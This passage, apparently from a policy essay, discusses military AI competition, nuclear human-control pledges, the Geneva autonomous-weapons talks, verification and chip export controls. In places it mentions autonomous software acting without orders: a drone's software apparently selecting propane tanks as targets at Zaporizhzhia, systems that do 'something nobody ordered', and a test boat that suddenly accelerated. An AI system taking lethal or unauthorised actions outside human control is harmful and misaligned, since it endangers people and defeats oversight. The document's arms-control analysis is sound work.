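Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) objects to the common description of military AI competition as an arms race. He reserves the term for rivals whose military spending or forces grow abnormally fast in response to each other. He cites an estimate that the Pentagon planned to spend about $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, or 0.7% of its budget. He also argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a battleship.

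He does not find this entirely reassuring. Countries could still neglect safety to deploy systems before their rivals, and combat could become too fast for humans to control. Neither requires a large budget. A government could do both by skipping six months of tests, which would save money.

American spending has grown since then. The Pentagon's request for fiscal year 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomy, about 1.3% of a total of roughly $1 trillion. That figure includes many drones that people fly by remote control, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier one. China's published defence budget has grown by about 7% a year since 2022 and has no separate figure for AI. The published totals therefore show little sign of an arms race between the two countries in Scharre's sense, but a race could easily go undetected in them because software is cheap relative to ships and aircraft,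 and much of the relevant investment is private.

Russia and Ukraine look much more like they are in an arms race. Each has copied the other's advances in drone guidance, sometimes within months. But countries at war have always done this, so we can't infer from Russia and Ukraine whether countries at peace would do the same.

### What governments give as their reasons

If the speed argument explains what governments do, some should cite their rivals' speed as a reason to automate. The United States does so most openly. In an AI strategy memorandum of January 2026, Hegseth told the Pentagon to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning software that does not reliably do what its users intend. In the model's terms, he judged that such software would harm its owner less than being the slower side would. When he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command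 that September, he also cited the pace of war. The 2023 directive on autonomous weapons still requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but this has never meant that a person must approve each shot.

China's public documents reveal less. The Communist Party's proposals of October 2025 for the next five-year plan call for faster "intelligentisation" of the armed forces, alongside mechanisation and better information systems. They don't present this as a response to American speed. A Chinese white paper on arms control the following month said that people must bear "the ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons must be under human control, but it didn't define control.

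Russia also accepts human control in general but resists any detailed version of it. In a comment to the UN in December 2024, it called such control "an important constraint" but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because they have no clear legal definition. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate said he saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of control, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He also argued that autonomous weapons had big advantages under the laws of war.

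Smaller states feel the pressure too. In February 2026, at an international summit on military AI in Spain, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while Russia and China moved fast. Only about a third of the countries present endorsed the summit's declaration, and the United States and China did not. Ukraine is automating mainly because of more immediate problems, Russian jamming and a shortage of pilots. Even so, LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists Ukraine among the states that supported or would accept a new protocol on autonomous weapons.

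Public documents are weak evidence of private motives. A defence ministry may exaggerate a rival's speed to win funding, or say nothing about its own fears to avoid looking weak. The American statements do show that the argument has reached policymakers, and rivals can read those statements and draw their own conclusions.

### What the existing limits cover

Most of the existing measures deal with the loss of human control, which belongs to the speed claim. Very few deal with spread.

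| Measure | Speed or spread | Whom it binds | How others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear pledges, 2022–2026 | Speed | Seven states, politically | No agreed method |
| US–China statement, November 2024 | Speed | Two states, politically | No agreed method |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Speed, through testing and human oversight | More than 50 states, politically, but not China or Russia | Published policies; no inspections |
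| US–China channel on AI incidents, September 2026 | Speed | Two states, politically | Whether the other side answers |
| Autonomous incidents agreement (proposal) | Speed | Nobody yet | Radar, cameras and witnesses |
| Instrument under the UN weapons convention, due by 2028 | Mainly speed | Undecided; at most the states that accept it | Undecided |
| Export controls on chips | Spread | Companies, by national law | Sales records, customs and visits to buyers |

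The United States launched the Political Declaration in 2023. States that endorse it promise to test military AI throughout its life, to have senior officials oversee the most serious uses, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An armed force that followed these rules would have fewer accidents. The first version also called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the version that states endorsed in November 2023 left this out.

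### The nuclear pledges

Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only Israel and North Korea have not promised to keep people in control of nuclear use. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the statements, which have important differences in wording.

| State | What it has said | Does it cover the information leaders receive? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions (2026) | Yes |
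| United Kingdom and France | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use (2022) | Yes |
| Pakistan | Supports human control of decisions on use; endorsed a 2024 summit document with wording close to the British and French | Yes, through the summit document |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" in the nuclear field (2026) | Unclear |
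| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024, with the United States) | No |
| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control" (2026) | No |

The last column matters because language models could still shape the advice that leaders receive, as Jensen and colleagues point out. A state whose pledge covers only the decision could automate every step before it without breaking the pledge.

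Even the broader pledges would permit some alarming systems. Perimeter, as former Soviet officers described it, kept a human in the loop. There was also a human in the loop during the 1983 false alarm, and there still would have been if Petrov had believed his screens. None of the pledges specifies how much time the person must have to decide or whether there must be a second source of information.

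They are also hard to verify. The Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that states had not agreed on definitions and were not discussing how to enforce the principle. In *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*, the association calls the principle necessary but "woefully insufficient".

The US–China statement has the same weaknesses. In November 2024, two months before Biden left office, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was still a useful step, because China had not joined the commitment the US, Britain and France made in 2022. The Trump administration has since restated the American position in its May 2026 report to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty conference.

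The pledges may last because states that are confident they could retaliate give up little by keeping them. North Korea has less reason for that confidence and has made no such pledge.

### Talking after an incident

In September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Such a channel is meant to let one government tell the other, before the other retaliates, that its own software has done something nobody ordered, but it does not limit any weapon.

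A government may not know at first how to explain an accidental attack, since it may need days to find out that its own software was responsible, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. Other states may also doubt its explanation, because a state that had attacked on purpose would blame its software too. The government could make its account more credible by making a sacrifice, such as grounding the kind of drone involved until engineers had found the fault.

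In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Under the 1972 agreement, the two navies agreed to avoid dangerous manoeuvres and mock attacks on each other's ships, signal their intentions, and meet regularly to discuss incidents. A new agreement could set similar rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft.

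The great advantage of this proposal is that it regulates behaviour. If an uncrewed boat must stay 500 metres from foreign warships, radar can show whether it did without anyone reading its code. The proposal would not prevent a fault like the one that made an American test boat suddenly accelerate in 2025, but it would give the other crew more distance and an agreed way to ask what was happening. It would be much less useful for limiting cyber operations, which radar cannot detect, or in a war, when armed forces approach each other to attack.

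### The Geneva talks

The most ambitious effort to limit autonomous weapons takes place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its parties have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. A group of government experts met formally for 30 days from 2024 to 2026 and adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to the group's chair, the report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is and requires enough control and human judgement to comply with the laws of war. It also lists ways to reduce risk and deals with responsibility when something goes wrong.

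Austria's delegate said the result was well below expectations. He said a few delegations, which he did not name, had demanded deletions and some fundamental changes at the last minute.

The definition matters as much as the rules. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. A weapon apparently has to do all three, so the definition would exclude targeting software such as Lavender or Maven, which does not engage targets, and most of Ukraine's guided drones, because a pilot selects the target. It would probably cover the Russian drone that hit Zaporizhzhia, if investigators are right that the software selected the propane tanks.

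The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

Countries at the UN talks agreed on two more years of work. Some delegations would not accept a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument, so the text has the experts "develop" one, conference president Julien Thöni explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts may recommend that it become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Thöni and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu,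 both called this a significant achievement. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

Both reactions are fair. The parties have agreed for the first time to work on a specific instrument by a set date. But a state that opposed binding rules in 2026 can oppose them again in 2028, and drone software has changed a great deal in less than two years.

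Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations. At least 35 of them must be outside the convention, since it has only 128 parties. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines began similarly, when governments frustrated with consensus talks negotiated their own ban.

That treaty also shows the limits of the method. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia or its ally Belarus, decided to leave because they wanted mines for their own defence. Autonomous drones could tempt these states too, because they are cheap and can help a small army hold a border. A ban on such drones would probably be hardest to maintain in the countries that gain most from their spread.

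The ICRC's proposal might be easier for such countries to accept. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects users can't predict, and restrict the rest. A small state could keep interceptors that shoot down drones. But armed groups can't join the convention, so it would affect them mainly by making states more careful about what they supply.

### Checking a promise about software

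Even if governments agreed on a rule, they would need a way to check whether others were following it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares this problem with nuclear arms control. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off.

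Nothing comparable exists for a trained model. Researchers can sometimes work out what parts of a model do, but Fujimoto and Benz say the methods are not mature enough to give evidence that all experts would accept. A state that opened its model to inspectors would also show a rival how to deceive the model. AI changes faster than diplomats usually negotiate, and most of the development is done by private companies, which would not be parties to a treaty.

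Whether an agreement survives can depend on how quickly cheating is discovered. Suppose A and B play the first game above every year, and each values a payoff next year at 80% of the same payoff this year. A government that secretly automates gets 4 a year instead of 3 until its rival finds out, and 2 a year from then on. Cheating leaves it worse off if it stays hidden for three years or less, but better off if it stays hidden for four. A software change may leave no sign until a war, whereas satellites can detect a missile base during the years it takes to build.

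Some limits could still be checked, most simply rules about hardware. The Zaporizhzhia drones had no antennas for contact with an operator, and investigators could see this in the wreckage without reading any code. If a rule required every armed drone to carry a radio link and respond to an order to abort, it would be fairly easy to check that the link was there but harder to check that the drone would respond. The rule would not guarantee control, because a drone can be programmed to ignore its radio link, and jamming can cut the link.

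Another proposal, made by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann in 2013, is for states to store the data from each attack, including the operator's commands, and give an international body a short code calculated from the file. The body could not reconstruct the secret data from the code. If an attack later caused a dispute, the state would hand over the file, and inspectors would calculate the code again. A matching code would show that nobody had altered the record since the attack, because any change to the file would produce a different code. It would not show that the operator had spent more than 20 seconds on the attack.

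Where limits on military AI are impossible to check, Fujimoto and Benz think states may do better with confidence-building measures, such as telling each other how they test it. They also discuss a harsher scheme called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI projects to deter it from seeking AI dominance. The scheme would need spies instead of inspectors, and it could be very dangerous in a crisis, when a rival might not be able to tell sabotage of an AI project from the first attack of a war.

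### Why chips are easier to control than copies

A country can impose export controls without its rival's agreement. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Very few factories can make these chips, each chip is a physical object with a buyer, and training a leading model takes thousands of them in data centers that use a lot of electricity. Officials can inspect shipments, question distributors and prosecute smugglers. They will miss some chips, but smugglers have to get every additional chip past them too.

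A single leak or publication is enough to make controls on an AI model fail, because every copy is as good as the original and can be shared without passing through customs. American law can also do little about models that other countries give away, and the leading open-weight models in the UK's cyber tests came from China.

Controls work less well further down the supply chain, because they don't cover the small computers that drones carry. One of these, the Jetson module, costs €685, so an armed group could equip 1,000 drones for about €685,000, and it could buy the modules in small batches through several countries. China is perhaps in a stronger position to limit supply, because its factories make so many drone parts. Since 2023 it has required licences to export some drones and components, but many of those components are also used in toys and farm equipment.

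Chip controls can also worsen the rivalry they are meant to manage. China sees them as an attempt to keep it permanently behind, which gives it a reason to build its own chip industry. The government that imposes controls can also trade them away. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved customers in China in return for 25% of the revenue.

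Neither kind of control affects the chips and models that people already have. A chip sold last year will keep working for years, and a government can't recall a model from a hard drive. How much this matters depends on how quickly an old model loses its value. A model used in cyber operations may lose much of its value within months, as defenders repair the flaws it can find. A model that recognises tanks loses value more slowly, because armies keep the same tanks for decades and the model will work until somebody changes how they look from above.
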